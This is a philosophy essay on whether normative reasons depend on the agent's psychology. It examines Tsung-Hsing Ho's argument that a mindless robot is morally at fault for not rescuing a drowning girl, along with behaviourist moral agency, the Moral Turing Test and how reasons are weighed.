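# Normative Reasons Independent of the Agent's Psychology, and the Moral Robot That Fails to Act on Them

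## What is a normative reason?

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against someone's doing something. For example, the fact that a child is drowning is a reason to pull her out of the water, and the fact that a joke will embarrass a guest is a reason not to tell it. Philosophers call such reasons normative because they bear on what people ought to do, whether or not they do it. Hume and Kant argued mostly about Reason, the mental faculty, and how far it can direct conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), philosophers have shifted their attention over the past sixty years or so to reasons in the plural, which they now use to think about obligation, excuse, rationality and moral praise.

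Philosophers disagree about how far normative reasons depend on the mind of the agent who has them. Internalists hold that an agent has a normative reason only if it is suitably related to what the agent is, or could be, motivated to do. Externalists deny this. The dispute now bears on robots too. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* (2021), Tsung-Hsing Ho imagines a robot with no emotions, consciousness or sense of self that sees a girl drowning and does nothing. Ho holds that the robot is morally at fault, because facts about moral norms, benefits and harms are reasons for it to act whether or not it can grasp them. Judging that claim requires knowing what "reason" means in it, since the word has several ordinary uses that are easily confused.

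### Favouring, motivating, explaining

In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into believing that she has been unfaithful. Othello's motivating reason, the consideration in light of which he acts, is that Desdemona has been unfaithful, which is false. The explanatory reason for the killing has to be true, and it is that Othello *believes* she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, whether or not infidelity could ever favour a murder, so Othello has no normative reason to kill her.

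The distinction between motivating and explanatory reasons follows how people think when they deliberate. Othello broods on what Desdemona did rather than on his own beliefs. Artūrs Logins, in *Normative Reasons* (2022), gives more everyday cases. Heavy traffic explains why someone is late, though nobody decides to be late because of it. An employer may believe he picked a candidate for her skills when a rival was equally skilled and the real explanation is a bias he would never admit. Logins grants that some of the cases philosophers use to draw this distinction are open to doubt. A person who goes for a run on a whim seems to act for no reason, but perhaps she has one and did not deliberate about it first. The argument about robots does not depend on how such cases are resolved, only on the difference between what favours an action and what motivates or explains it.

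One fact can play more than one of these roles. Suppose a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity. That fact is a normative reason for the Chancellor to introduce the tax, and it may also be the reason for which she introduces it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. She conforms to the normative reason, because she does what it favours, but she does not act for it.

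A normative reason can be present when nobody responds to it. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon considers a driver whose car will hit a pedestrian unless the driver turns the wheel. That fact is a reason to turn it. A review in The New York Review of Books points out that the reason is there whether or not the driver turns the wheel, and that it helps to explain the driver's action only if the driver recognises it and acts on it.

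### Why most philosophers take reasons to be facts

In ordinary speech, people cite many kinds of things as reasons to visit the Isle of Wight, such as the weather, a birthday or a wish to see red squirrels. But each can be restated as a clause beginning with "that": that the weather will be fine, that it is your birthday, that you want to see squirrels. And only what is actually the case can favour a trip. If it is going to rain on Sunday, the weather is no reason to go that day, even if the traveller firmly expects sunshine. Most philosophers conclude that normative reasons are facts.

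According to Logins, debate once centred on the reasons for which people act, which Donald Davidson in 1963 took to be pairs of mental states that cause the action, such as a desire for a beer and a belief that there is one in the fridge. Towards the end of the twentieth century, Scanlon, Derek Parfit and John Skorupski turned attention to reasons *to* act. On their view, a fire in a building is a reason for everyone inside to get out, whatever is going on in their heads. Most parties accept that the reason is the fire and not a mental state, but internalists dispute that it is a reason for each person regardless of that person's psychology.

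Some philosophers reject even the claim that reasons are facts. Nathan Howard (2021), in *Ambidextrous Reasons (or Why Reasons First's Reasons Aren't Facts)*, calls it the orthodox view and argues against it. He starts from a familiar puzzle in which a demon threatens to hurt you unless you value a saucer of mud for its own sake. The threat gives you a reason to value the mud, but a reason of the wrong kind, since it does not make the mud any good. Howard argues that some single facts give reasons of both the right and the wrong kind for the same attitude. If each reason were identical to the fact, a theory that explains goodness by the right-kind reasons alone would have to both include and exclude that fact. He suggests that facts instead constitute reasons, roughly as clay constitutes a statue. The robot's case looks much the same on either view, because the reason still either is, or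 is constituted by, a fact about a child in the water.

People can also act sensibly on false beliefs. If a guest believes a glass of poison is wine, there is a reason for her not to drink it, but she isn't unreasonable if she does. Many philosophers therefore distinguish objective reasons, which are the facts a well-informed adviser would mention, from subjective or apparent reasons, which depend on the agent's beliefs or evidence. "Normative reason" by itself means the objective kind, though some philosophers hold that facts an agent has no way of knowing don't affect what she ought to do.

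An agent may also have a subjective reason that they cannot use. Logins shows this with a television game in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host, who must open a door that is neither the contestant's choice nor the one hiding the car, then reveals a goat. The contestant's first pick still has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the other closed door has a two-in-three chance, and switching is the better bet. Many contestants cannot see this, so they are in no position to reason from the evidence for switching, even though they have all of it.

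### A relation between a fact, an agent and an action

A fact is a reason only in relation to an agent and an action. Scanlon writes this as a four-place relation, R(*p*, *x*, *c*, *a*), in which the fact *p* is a reason for the agent *x*, in circumstances *c*, to do *a*, as Bruce Russell explains in his review of *Being Realistic About Reasons*. Robertson uses a simpler relation between a fact, an agent and an action, and adds that several facts usually contribute to one reason and that the same facts can provide different reasons. Strictly, then, identifying a reason requires specifying the whole relation.

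A fact need not be a reason for a given agent. Ronnie loves dancing, and there will be dancing at tonight's party. On a simple desire-based theory, the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go because it helps explain why going would get him something he wants. Someone who can't bear dancing may know the same fact and have no such reason.

An agent's abilities, as well as their desires, can affect what reasons they have. Ho observes that when a child is drowning, people who can swim may have a reason that requires them to jump in, while people who cannot swim have no such reason. The child's danger, rather than the swimmer's ability, seems to favour the rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, an entry on agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons, reports the suggestion that ability is an enabling condition, something that must hold for another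 fact to be a reason for a particular agent to do a particular thing. Both sides in the dispute about robots can agree that there are enabling conditions, but they disagree about whether some state of the agent's mind is always one of them.

Scanlon also separates the general part of a claim about reasons from the particular part. The general part, which he calls a pure normative claim, is for example that for any *x*, if doing something would cause *x* pain, then *x* has a reason to avoid it. The particular part is the fact that sliding a hand along a certain knife would hurt a certain person. Together they imply that this person has a reason not to do it. The notation does not specify what *x* can be, so whether *x* can be a machine has to be argued separately.

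### Weighing, and the two roles of reasons

Suppose a joke is funny but will embarrass someone at the table. The first fact is a reason to tell the joke, and the second is a reason not to. Each is a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. If the embarrassment matters more, the speaker ought to keep quiet, but the fact that the joke is funny is still a reason to tell it. If neither reason defeats the other, she may tell the joke, but it is not true that she ought to.

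Together, these reasons determine whether the speaker ought to tell the joke, may tell it or must not, which philosophers call their deontic role. She should also take them into account when deciding, which is their deliberative role. If she deliberates well, she will hold back *because* the joke would embarrass someone, and that normative reason is then also her motivating reason.

In the joke example, the same facts play both roles, but it is not obvious that they do in every case. Captain Sullenberger landed an Airbus that had lost all thrust, and no one died. He later said that he had not been thinking about the lives at stake and suggested that doing so would have been a distraction. The danger to the passengers was surely a reason to land the plane as he did, but perhaps not one that it made sense for him to deliberate with. A few philosophers draw the strong conclusion that no single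 concept of a reason can play both roles.

Which role of a reason one treats as basic affects what else one will accept about reasons. John Broome starts from the deontic role and says that a reason for an action is, roughly, a consideration that plays the "for" part in a weighing explanation of why someone ought, or ought not, to do it. Bernard Williams can be read as starting from deliberation, since he holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her there from motivations she already has. Broome's formula does not mention the agent's powers of thought, so on its face it allows a robot that cannot deliberate to have reasons, which is clearly harder to accept on Williams's formula. Scanlon and Parfit think neither definition is needed, because the idea of counting in favour is too basic to explain in other terms.

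Weight is a metaphor, and reasons do not always add up as weights do. A consideration that matters in one setting may matter less in another, and some reasons may not be comparable at all. Some philosophers think that certain moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would take an innocent life, silence opposing reasons instead of outweighing them. And if people always ought to do what the weightiest reasons favour, it is hard to explain how heroic acts could go beyond duty. These problems are serious for a general theory, but they matter less for a capable robot beside a pond, since in the case as Ho describes it there are hardly any opposing reasons.

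### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

Suppose that phoning a friend would make her happy. Thomas Nagel's way of classifying the reason to phone is to ask which general principle lies behind it. There are two candidates, where *p* is any person and *A* any act:

- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

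In the first principle, the condition does not mention *p*, so the reason is agent-neutral, and a stranger's happiness would have given just as much reason to phone. In the second, the condition refers back to *p*, which makes the reason agent-relative. The standard example of an agent-neutral theory is utilitarianism, on which everyone should promote welfare, no matter whose it is. The standard agent-relative example is egoism, on which each person should promote their own. Every reason refers back to the agent in the trivial sense that the action must be one this agent can perform, so the definition has to set that kind of reference aside.

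Ho's own example is James, a seven-year-old whose obesity endangers his health. Making him lose weight would be good for him, but it would override his wishes. His doctor and his mother share these agent-neutral reasons for and against it. His mother also has an agent-relative reason, which is that he is her son. Ho needs the distinction because he thinks humans have certain agent-relative reasons towards one another that robots lack.

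An agent-relative reason refers to the agent, but not necessarily to anything in the agent's mind. That James is her son, for example, is a fact about kinship. Likewise, a theory can hold that all reasons ultimately rest on desires without making them all agent-relative. As the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons classifies basic normative principles, not theories about what gives those principles their standing.

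### Why the distinction does not refute internalism

Ho distinguishes motivating from normative reasons to prevent a misunderstanding. He writes that motivating reasons are in the agent's mind and that he is discussing only normative ones. This clarification is fair, but it does not show that normative reasons are independent of the agent's mind, because internalism is itself a thesis about normative reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) makes clear in its entry on internal and external reasons.

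In that entry's example, a couple, Max and Caroline, are deciding whether to have dinner at a restaurant called the Alcove. Caroline mentions in its favour that it serves onion rings the size of doughnuts. An internalist can agree that her reason is a fact about onion rings rather than a state of her mind, and that it would still count in favour of going if she stayed at home. The internalist adds only that this fact is not a reason *for her* unless it is suitably connected with something that does or could motivate her. Likewise, an internalist can grant that the girl is drowning, that her danger is a fact about the world and not about the robot, and that the robot could save her, yet deny that any of this gives the robot a reason to do so.

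## How can a robot be at fault without understanding reasons?

Ho asks how he can speak of a robot's reasons at all. He defines a moral agent by its behaviour and ignores whatever goes on inside it, yet grasping a reason seems to require a mind.

He takes up the puzzle while arguing mainly against what he calls the equivalence thesis, the claim that humans and robots in the same circumstances have the same moral reasons. He rejects it because he thinks humans have some reasons to help one another that robots lack. But he also thinks humans and robots share many reasons, so he has to explain how a robot without a mind could have any. His explanation takes little more than a page, and much of it relies on the case of the drowning girl.

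### A moral agent without a mind

Ho does not count his robot as a person because it lacks emotions, consciousness and a sense of self. He models it on the household robots in the film *I, Robot* (2004), which run errands and obey moral rules without supervision. He excludes a self-conscious robot in the film because he thinks it would be a person. He assumes without argument that mindless robots like the others are possible.

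Ho counts such a robot as a moral agent by adopting the behaviourist conception, on which a moral agent is anything whose conduct has effects that can be judged right or wrong. On what he calls psychological conceptions, a moral agent must respond to moral reasons, perhaps even emotionally, and be able to justify its judgments. He admits that these may be closer to what philosophers and laypeople have in mind, and he does not claim that the behaviourist conception is correct. He adopts it because people who want to leave a robot unsupervised mainly need to know that its behaviour will conform to moral norms. He started from the same practical concern in *Reflection on the Moral Anthropomorphism of Robots* (2020), where he argued that robots should face tighter limits than humans on overriding people's wishes for their own good.

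The main source for the behaviourist conception is Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They distinguish being a source of good or evil from being responsible for what one does. A search dog that finds a lost child does good, for example, though nobody holds the dog morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality".

On their account, whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to record. Someone who watches a program play hundreds of games of noughts and crosses sees its way of playing change with experience. Someone who reads the code sees only a fixed rule for updating stored numbers. At the chosen level, an agent has to meet three conditions:

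- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Morality then works as a threshold on the recorded features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it. For instance, a hospital thermostat that monitors patients might count as good if their measured well-being stays within an agreed distance of a target.

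Ho's version is looser because he keeps the idea of a source of moral action but does not mention the three conditions. He calls behaviourism a popular thesis in robot ethics, though not everyone he cites for it obviously supports it. For example, Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to show differences between human moral agents and computers.

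### The Moral Turing Test

Ho explains the behaviourist conception with a test that Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000. It adapts Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser restricted the conversation to morality, hoping to avoid disputes about which ethical standards are correct. Bernd Carsten Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, quotes their criterion that a machine is a moral agent if interrogators cannot identify it more often than chance.

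A machine could fail this test by behaving noticeably better than people, so Allen and his co-authors suggested a comparative version. A judge reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did and decides whether one acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge does not rate it the worse of the two.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that neither version tests conduct. The first evaluates conversation about morality, and the second relies on descriptions of actions. Someone can correctly say that helping people is good yet never help anyone. Ho's version largely avoids this objection because it tests what the machine does. Under this version, a self-driving car is a moral agent "in the driving dimension" if an outside observer cannot tell its driving from that of a morally good human. A robot that matched good humans in every part of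 daily life would be a whole moral agent.

Researchers have run versions of the written test on language models. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a human or GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness, which is consistent with passing the comparative test. But they did better than chance when asked to identify the source. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) attributes their success to the lower emotional engagement of the AI's answers. It also reports that, in a later experiment, people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above an expert ethicist's.

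We can't infer much from these results about how a robot would do beside a pond. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared six language models with non-experts and professional philosophers. On standard ethical vignettes, which highlight the morally relevant features, the models generally did better than the non-experts. On vignettes that mixed those features with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than humans at finding the relevant features. A rescue robot wouldn't be given a description of the scene that highlights the drowning child, so it would have to pick out the child as relevant itself and then act.

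Another critic, Diane Proudfoot (2024), argues in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* that a test of mere behaviour is a poor test of moral agency. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, would rather have designers build systems that explicitly represent how norms enter into their decisions, so that people can check them. Stahl objects that current computers do not capture the meaning of the data they process, and so reflect morality only in a very basic sense.

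Ho can accept much of Stahl's complaint, since it nearly describes the robot Ho stipulates, and Ho adopts the behaviourist conception only as a working assumption. But Ho still has to show that a machine that is a moral agent only in this thin sense has reasons to act.

### The father and the robot

Ho first uses the drowning girl to show that reasons can differ in strength. Her father and a stranger are both nearby and swim well. Both have reason to save her, but the father's is stronger, and people might criticise him if he waited to see whether the stranger would jump in first.

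Ho returns to the father's case to answer the puzzle. The father is likely to go in at once, without deliberating. Ho counts the father's skill as a swimmer as a normative reason that obliges him to go to her rescue. The father may not think about this reason, and Ho holds that he does not act on it. His action still meets the requirement, and the reason still justifies the action.

Suppose a robot sees the girl drowning and does nothing. Ho says the robot is morally faulty because it fails to do what normative reasons demand, not because it cannot deliberate about those reasons. If the father can meet a requirement without thinking about the reason behind it, the robot can presumably fail to meet one without thinking about the reason either.

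The two cases are less alike than this suggests. The father does not deliberate, but he sees that his daughter is in danger and jumps in because of it. Most people would say that he acts for a reason. Deliberating about a reason is only one way of responding to it, and he could explain afterwards why he jumped. So the case shows that a reason can apply to someone who doesn't stop to think about it, but not that a reason can apply to something incapable of understanding it.

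The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from behavioural competence, a disposition to do what they support. Each can occur without the other, since some people know what is right but are disinclined to do it, while others reason badly about ethics but reliably behave well. This gives Ho some support, because it means good conduct does not require good moral reasoning. But a person who reasons badly about ethics still understands something about why a drowning child matters, whereas Ho's robot understands nothing. A closer human counterpart would be a father who stays on the bank because his daughter's death means nothing to him. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether such a father has a reason to jump in.

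### The argument step by step

Ho does not set out his argument formally, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Facts about moral norms, potential benefits and potential harms are normative reasons.
2. These facts obtain whatever psychological features a robot has or lacks.
3. So, where these facts bear on what a robot could do, they are reasons for the robot, whether or not it can comprehend them.
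4. When a girl is drowning and a robot is able to save her, these reasons require the robot to save her.
5. A moral agent that fails to do what normative reasons require of it is morally at fault.
6. The robot is a moral agent in the behaviourist sense, and it sees the girl and does nothing.
7. So the robot is morally at fault.

Ho does argue for the first premise, pointing out that moral philosophers often use normative reasons to assess whether an act is permissible, whatever the agent was thinking. He later adds that it is for normative ethics, not a theory of moral agency, to settle which facts provide reasons. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a behaviourist about agency must give up talk of reasons.

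Ho asserts premise 2 without much argument, but it hardly needs one if it concerns only facts like the depth of the water and the danger to the girl. Step 3 is more doubtful. Ho does not distinguish it from premise 2, and covers both by saying that the facts in question "do not depend on or presuppose any psychological features of robots". The father's case comes closest to an argument for step 3, but it involves someone who understands what is at stake.

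Premise 4 is a judgment about the example that few people who grant step 3 would dispute. It depends on the robot being able to carry out the rescue, as Ho's remark about people who cannot swim implies. Ho asserts premise 5 without argument, and he does not say there whether being "morally faulty" is a kind of wrongdoing or closer to a malfunction. Premise 6 is true by stipulation. An internalist would reject step 3, but Ho never discusses internalism in the paper.

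### Why designers need to talk about reasons

Ho also gives a practical argument for speaking of reasons. Designers of a moral robot have to decide which actions it may take and which it must. They base those decisions on facts about norms, benefits and harms, and such facts are normative reasons. So designers need the concept of a normative reason even if they care only about how the robot behaves.

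A scene from *I, Robot* shows the kind of decision involved. A car accident leaves a detective and a girl drowning, and a passing robot can save only one of them. The detective repeatedly tells it to save the girl. The robot calculates that he has a 45% chance of survival and she has 11%, and it saves him. Ho uses the scene to explain why the detective later distrusts robots, but it also illustrates the designers' problem. They had to decide whether the odds of survival should count for more than the girl's youth and how much weight to give the detective's request, and they could not have settled either question by studying the robot's circuits.

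The difficulty is that these facts are first of all reasons for the designers. That children sometimes drown is a reason for engineers to build a robot that rescues them, much as the fact that children fall out of windows is a reason for a builder to fit window guards, which have no reasons of their own. Ho could reply that the designers are deciding what the *robot* may do, which he believes sometimes differs from what they could permissibly do in its place. But this difference can also be described in terms of the designers' reasons, because people can have good reason to build a machine that will not do something they would be free to do themselves.

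### From a fact to a reason for the robot

The main gap in the argument is that the girl's danger may not be a reason *for the robot*, even though it does not depend on the robot's mind. Premises 1 and 2 describe only what sort of thing a reason is. Step 3 also requires an account of what makes a fact a reason for a particular agent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Ho cites treats as a separate question.

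A smoke alarm that stays silent while a family's house burns is faulty. The fire and the danger to the family are real whatever is inside the alarm, and it should have sounded. Yet it would be odd to say that the fire was a reason for the alarm to sound in the way that it was a reason for the family to get out. To complete his argument, Ho would have to show that the robot's relation to the girl's danger is more like her father's than like the alarm's relation to the fire. The robot can do far more than an alarm can, which may well matter, but Ho does not explain how.

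Ho says reasons are "available" to robots in the sense that the reasons can justify what robots do, not that robots can use them to justify anything. Perhaps he is talking only about evaluation, and means that facts about harm and benefit give people a standard for judging the robot's conduct. Step 3 is much easier to accept on this reading. But people can also judge a smoke alarm by a standard, so the robot's fault might amount to no more than the alarm's.

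Kenneth Einar Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009) ties evaluation more closely to guidance than Ho does. On Himma's account, saying that moral standards govern someone's behaviour means that the standards should guide it, and that people should *hence* evaluate it by them. Ho evaluates the robot by its reasons without requiring that it be able to take guidance from them. He may be entitled to do so, but Himma regards the connection between guidance and evaluation as a comparatively uncontroversial part of the concept, so Ho needs to explain why it fails.

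Ho also cannot appeal to a general principle that facts of this kind are reasons for every agent able to act on them, since he argues that robots lack certain reasons to help people because they have no emotions. On his view, an agent's psychology sometimes affects which reasons it has, so he needs to explain why it doesn't affect the reason to save a drowning child.

One possible repair is to argue that if the robot is a moral agent, then moral requirements apply to it, and that perhaps any agent has a reason to do what morality requires of it. Philosophers call the second claim moral rationalism, and many accept it. The first claim, however, depends heavily on the behaviourist conception, which Ho adopted without saying that it is correct.

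### Would a flood be a moral agent?

The behaviourist conception, as Ho states it, seems to count far too many things as moral agents. A flood that drowns a village has effects that people can judge to be very bad. Floridi and Sanders explain in *Artificial Evil* that moral thinkers have traditionally distinguished such events from human wrongdoing. War and torture are moral evils because they come from human agency, while floods and earthquakes are natural evils. If a moral agent is anything with morally assessable effects, that distinction disappears.

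Ho considers this objection in a footnote about natural events in general. He replies first that the objection is a problem for behaviourism, which he is examining because it is popular in robot ethics and makes the equivalence thesis look plausible. He also replies that the equivalence thesis concerns only agents that can perform as morally as humans do, and natural events cannot.

These replies are good enough for Ho's main purpose, because a critic of a thesis can borrow its supporters' assumptions, and nobody thinks that humans and floods have the same moral reasons. But Ho himself claims that the robot is at fault, so he needs to say what the robot has that the flood lacks. The first reply doesn't help with this.

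Floridi and Sanders answer that a person is no different from an earthquake if we record only whether each affects its surroundings, so they add their three conditions to tell the two apart. A flood does not meet them all, because it does not revise the rules by which it moves. But the conditions may still be too weak. Giacomo Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that octopus tentacles meet all three, and it would be strange to accuse a tentacle of ignoring a moral reason.

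Ho's second reply suggests a better answer than the one he gives. By stipulation, the robot can do what moral reasons favour across the whole range of situations that a decent person handles, unlike a flood, a tentacle or a smoke alarm. It is at least plausible that facts about harm are reasons for anything that can conform to them so broadly. But Ho never proposes this as an account of what it takes to have a reason, and an internalist would ask why the ability to behave *as if* one cared about reasons should be enough.

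Another problem with defining moral agency by effects is that the robot at the pond does nothing. The girl would also have drowned if a lamp post had been standing there instead. Unlike a lamp post, the robot detected her with its sensors and could have pulled her out. So whether the robot is at fault must depend partly on what it can detect and do, and Ho needs to explain why it doesn't also depend on what the robot can understand.

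## Which facts are reasons, and do any concern the agent's mind?

Ho says that a robot's reasons come from facts about moral norms, benefits and harms, and that these facts do not depend on its psychology. But he also thinks that love, loyalty and the capacity for resentment give people reasons that robots lack, so on his view some reasons do depend on the agent's mind. Whether he can hold both claims depends partly on what each kind of fact involves.

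### Benefits and harms

Benefits and harms often consist in how someone feels. Drilling a tooth without anaesthetic harms the patient mainly because it hurts. Ho accepts this, and writes that feelings of happiness and life satisfaction partly make up a person's well-being. The girl in the pond is presumably terrified, and her parents will grieve if she dies. These facts about their minds are among the reasons to pull her out. Ho's claim therefore has to concern only the psychology of the agent who must act. Neither the girl's terror nor her parents' grief depends on what is going on inside the robot.

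The claim is less secure when the agent is the one who might suffer. A swimmer has some reason to stay out of an icy river, because the cold would hurt her. Ho's robot feels nothing, so it has no reason of this kind. He says in a footnote that robots like it are not moral patients (beings whose own interests count morally), or at least have a much lower status than people. So humans seem to have a class of reasons that robots lack, even apart from love and resentment. These reasons are prudential rather than moral, but they can affect what morality demands, since most people think a stranger need not risk her life to save someone else's.

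An agent's beliefs can also be reasons for that agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who decides to see his doctor because he is convinced that the Security Services are pursuing him. His conviction is a fact about his own mind, but it counts in favour of the visit, much as a rash would. Because of such cases, Ho could not extend his claim to all reasons, and he does not try to. The cases do not establish internalism, however, because internalism is a claim about every normative reason.

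### Norms and the risk of counting twice

It is less clear what a moral norm contributes. "Norm" can mean a rule that people have adopted, or a principle that is correct whether or not anyone has adopted it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes an approach to machine ethics in which researchers start from a list of norms, stipulate that they are moral, and call an agent's behaviour moral insofar as it complies with them. This gives engineers a clear test, but stipulating that a rule is moral does not make it a moral reason. If the list contained a rule against entering ponds, the rule would not by itself count against saving the girl.

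Suppose the norm is a correct principle, such as that anyone who can easily save a life must do so. Philosophers disagree about whether such a principle has authority over people who do not care about it. Even if it does, it may not supply a reason of its own. A designer might list three considerations in favour of the rescue: the girl will otherwise drown, a norm requires the rescue, and leaving her would be wrong. But the norm requires the rescue because people in her position otherwise drown, and that is also why leaving her would be wrong. A designer who weighted each item separately and added them up would count the girl's death three times.

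Most moral philosophers take requirements to rest on reasons. Sachs (2015) calls this the least controversial part of the programme that puts reasons first in ethics. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that if calling an act wrong is an all-things-considered verdict, its wrongness cannot be a reason at all. Such a verdict must already take into account every reason for and against the act, and if wrongness were a further reason, the verdict would have left it out. Ulrike Heuer replies in *Wrongness and reasons* (2010) that Dancy wrongly assumes that a reason must be able to alter the balance of reasons. If she is right, an act's wrongness could be a reason not to do it even though it never changes that balance.

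Derek Parfit gives the example of a medicine that is the best available because it is the safest and most effective. Someone who recommends it as the best does give a reason to take it, but it would be odd to claim that there are three reasons to take it because it is the safest, the most effective *and* the best. Parfit calls the last reason derivative, because all its force comes from the other two. Philip Stratton-Lake, in a chapter of Kirchin's *Reading Parfit* (2017), objects that a medicine's being good and its relieving a fever are different facts, so if both are reasons, there are two reasons. He thinks Parfit should say that the derivative reason adds no weight. This means giving up the natural assumption that two reasons for doing something always make a stronger case than one.

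Parfit seems not to have treated wrongness in the same way. In another chapter of Kirchin's collection, David McNaughton and Piers Rawling consider an act that inflicts pointless suffering. On Parfit's theory, the act violates a valid moral principle because of the suffering, and it is wrong because it violates that principle. They read him as counting the suffering, the violation and the wrongness as three independent reasons against the act, and they call this triple counting. They add that a law-abiding person would need to count only twice, because being illegal is the same thing as violating the law.

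Scanlon explains wrongness in terms of which principles people could reasonably reject. Critics have raised a related objection to his theory, that it adds nothing to the features that make an act wrong. In *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy*, Stratton-Lake answers that Scanlon is explaining what wrongness *is*, not what makes particular acts wrong. But Stratton-Lake thinks a version of the objection survives, because Scanlon also treats an act's wrongness as a reason not to do it.

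Darwall (2010), in *But It Would Be Wrong*, defends the extra reason. On his account, a wrong act violates a demand that people legitimately make of one another. This disrespects their authority to make the demand, which counts against the act in addition to whatever else is bad about it. If a man secretly reads a friend's diary after she has asked him not to, she may never find out or suffer for it, but he has still violated a demand she was entitled to make.

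This defence offers Ho little help. Darwall connects moral demands with P. F. Strawson's "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and indignation, through which people hold one another answerable. Strawson contrasted these with an objective attitude, which treats a human being as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Ho thinks that resentment and gratitude towards robots are misplaced, so he would presumably recommend taking something like the objective attitude towards them. If norms supply a separate reason only in the way Darwall describes, it is doubtful that robots have that reason.

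Ho can avoid these disputes in the pond case because he does not need the norm as a separate reason. Kieran Setiya, also writing in Kirchin's collection, tentatively defends the claim that when an act is wrong, the facts that make it wrong are decisive reasons against it. If so, the girl's danger is reason enough to help her. A designer could still use norms as principles about which facts count as reasons and how much weight each has.

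### The rescue in *I, Robot*

A norm that favours children would work this way. In the film, the robot gives the detective a 45% chance of survival and the girl 11%. Suppose each has that chance if the robot goes to them, and dies if it doesn't. If both lives count equally, the robot should go to the detective, because that saves 0.45 lives on average, while going to the girl saves 0.11.

Suppose a norm multiplies the value of saving a child by *w*. The robot should then save the girl only if 0.11 × *w* is greater than 0.45, so *w* must be more than about 4.1. Even a norm that counts a child's life four times as much would not change the verdict. If the man had a 10% chance of getting out by himself, going to him would raise his chances by only 35 percentage points, and the threshold would fall to about 3.2.

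One argument for favouring the girl is that she has longer to live. Suppose that she could expect another 70 years and the man another 45. Her rescue would then be worth only about 1.6 times his, other things equal, which is nowhere near enough. But a designer who scored rescues by expected years of life, and then also tripled the score for any child, would get a different result:

| What the score counts | Man | Girl | Robot saves |
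|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, equally | 0.45 | 0.11 | Man |
| Lives, with a child's tripled | 0.45 | 0.33 | Man |
| Years of life | 20.25 | 7.7 | Man |
| Years of life, with a child's tripled | 20.25 | 23.1 | Girl |

If the designer tripled children's scores because they have longer to live, the last row counts the girl's extra years twice, and the robot saves her only because of the mistake. If the norm has some other basis, such as a special duty to protect children, there is no double counting and the last row may be correct.

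The man's request that the robot save the girl might also count. It would change the verdict by itself only if it reduced the weight of saving him by about three quarters. If it halved that weight and a norm doubled the weight of saving the girl, the robot would still save him, because the weights would be 0.225 for him and 0.22 for her.

No one could tell from the final scores alone which of these considerations had gone into them. Knoks and Slavkovik make a similar complaint about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn the most numerical reward. The standard set-up gives an action in a given situation a single number, yet there are usually several reasons of different kinds for and against it. In their example, someone has to break a promise to meet a friend for dinner to save a drowning child. The rescue is right, but the outweighed promise helps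 explain why the rescuer feels the need to apologise afterwards.

The detective says of the girl's chances that "11% is more than enough", which suggests he is thinking of a rule rather than a multiplier. The rule would be that rescuers should go to the child unless her case is nearly hopeless. His own 45% chance would then not matter, but a 99% chance would not matter either, which is harder to accept.

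### Reasons that only humans have

Ho thinks the detective's distrust of robots is about more than the odds, because the robot that overrode his wishes could not care about him. He uses the case to argue against the equivalence thesis, the view that robots have the same moral reasons as humans. Some writers expect robots to surpass humans morally. People might then learn ethics from robots, as Go players learn from AlphaGo, the program that beat human masters of the game. Robots might even stop people from harming themselves. Ho calls this robot paternalism, because the robots would be interfering with people against their will and for their own good.

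Ho's argument starts from Strawson's observation that people expect goodwill from one another, even from strangers, and react with gratitude or resentment to how they are treated. Gary Watson reads Strawson as holding that such attitudes are ways of valuing things, and that valuing something involves taking certain considerations as reasons. Ho infers that taking part in human relationships gives people reasons. In his example, Jane falls on some stairs and cannot get up for a moment. Charlie, a stranger, sees her and walks away. Ho thinks Charlie was not obliged to help, since Jane could soon get up by herself, but had a reason to show concern. He also thinks Jane has a reason to resent Charlie's indifference.

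Ho calls reasons of this kind human-relative, meaning that they are agent-relative reasons people have simply as participants in human relationships. They are also pro tanto. If Jane waves Charlie away, he may reasonably ask again whether she needs help, but the reason does not entitle him to harass her.

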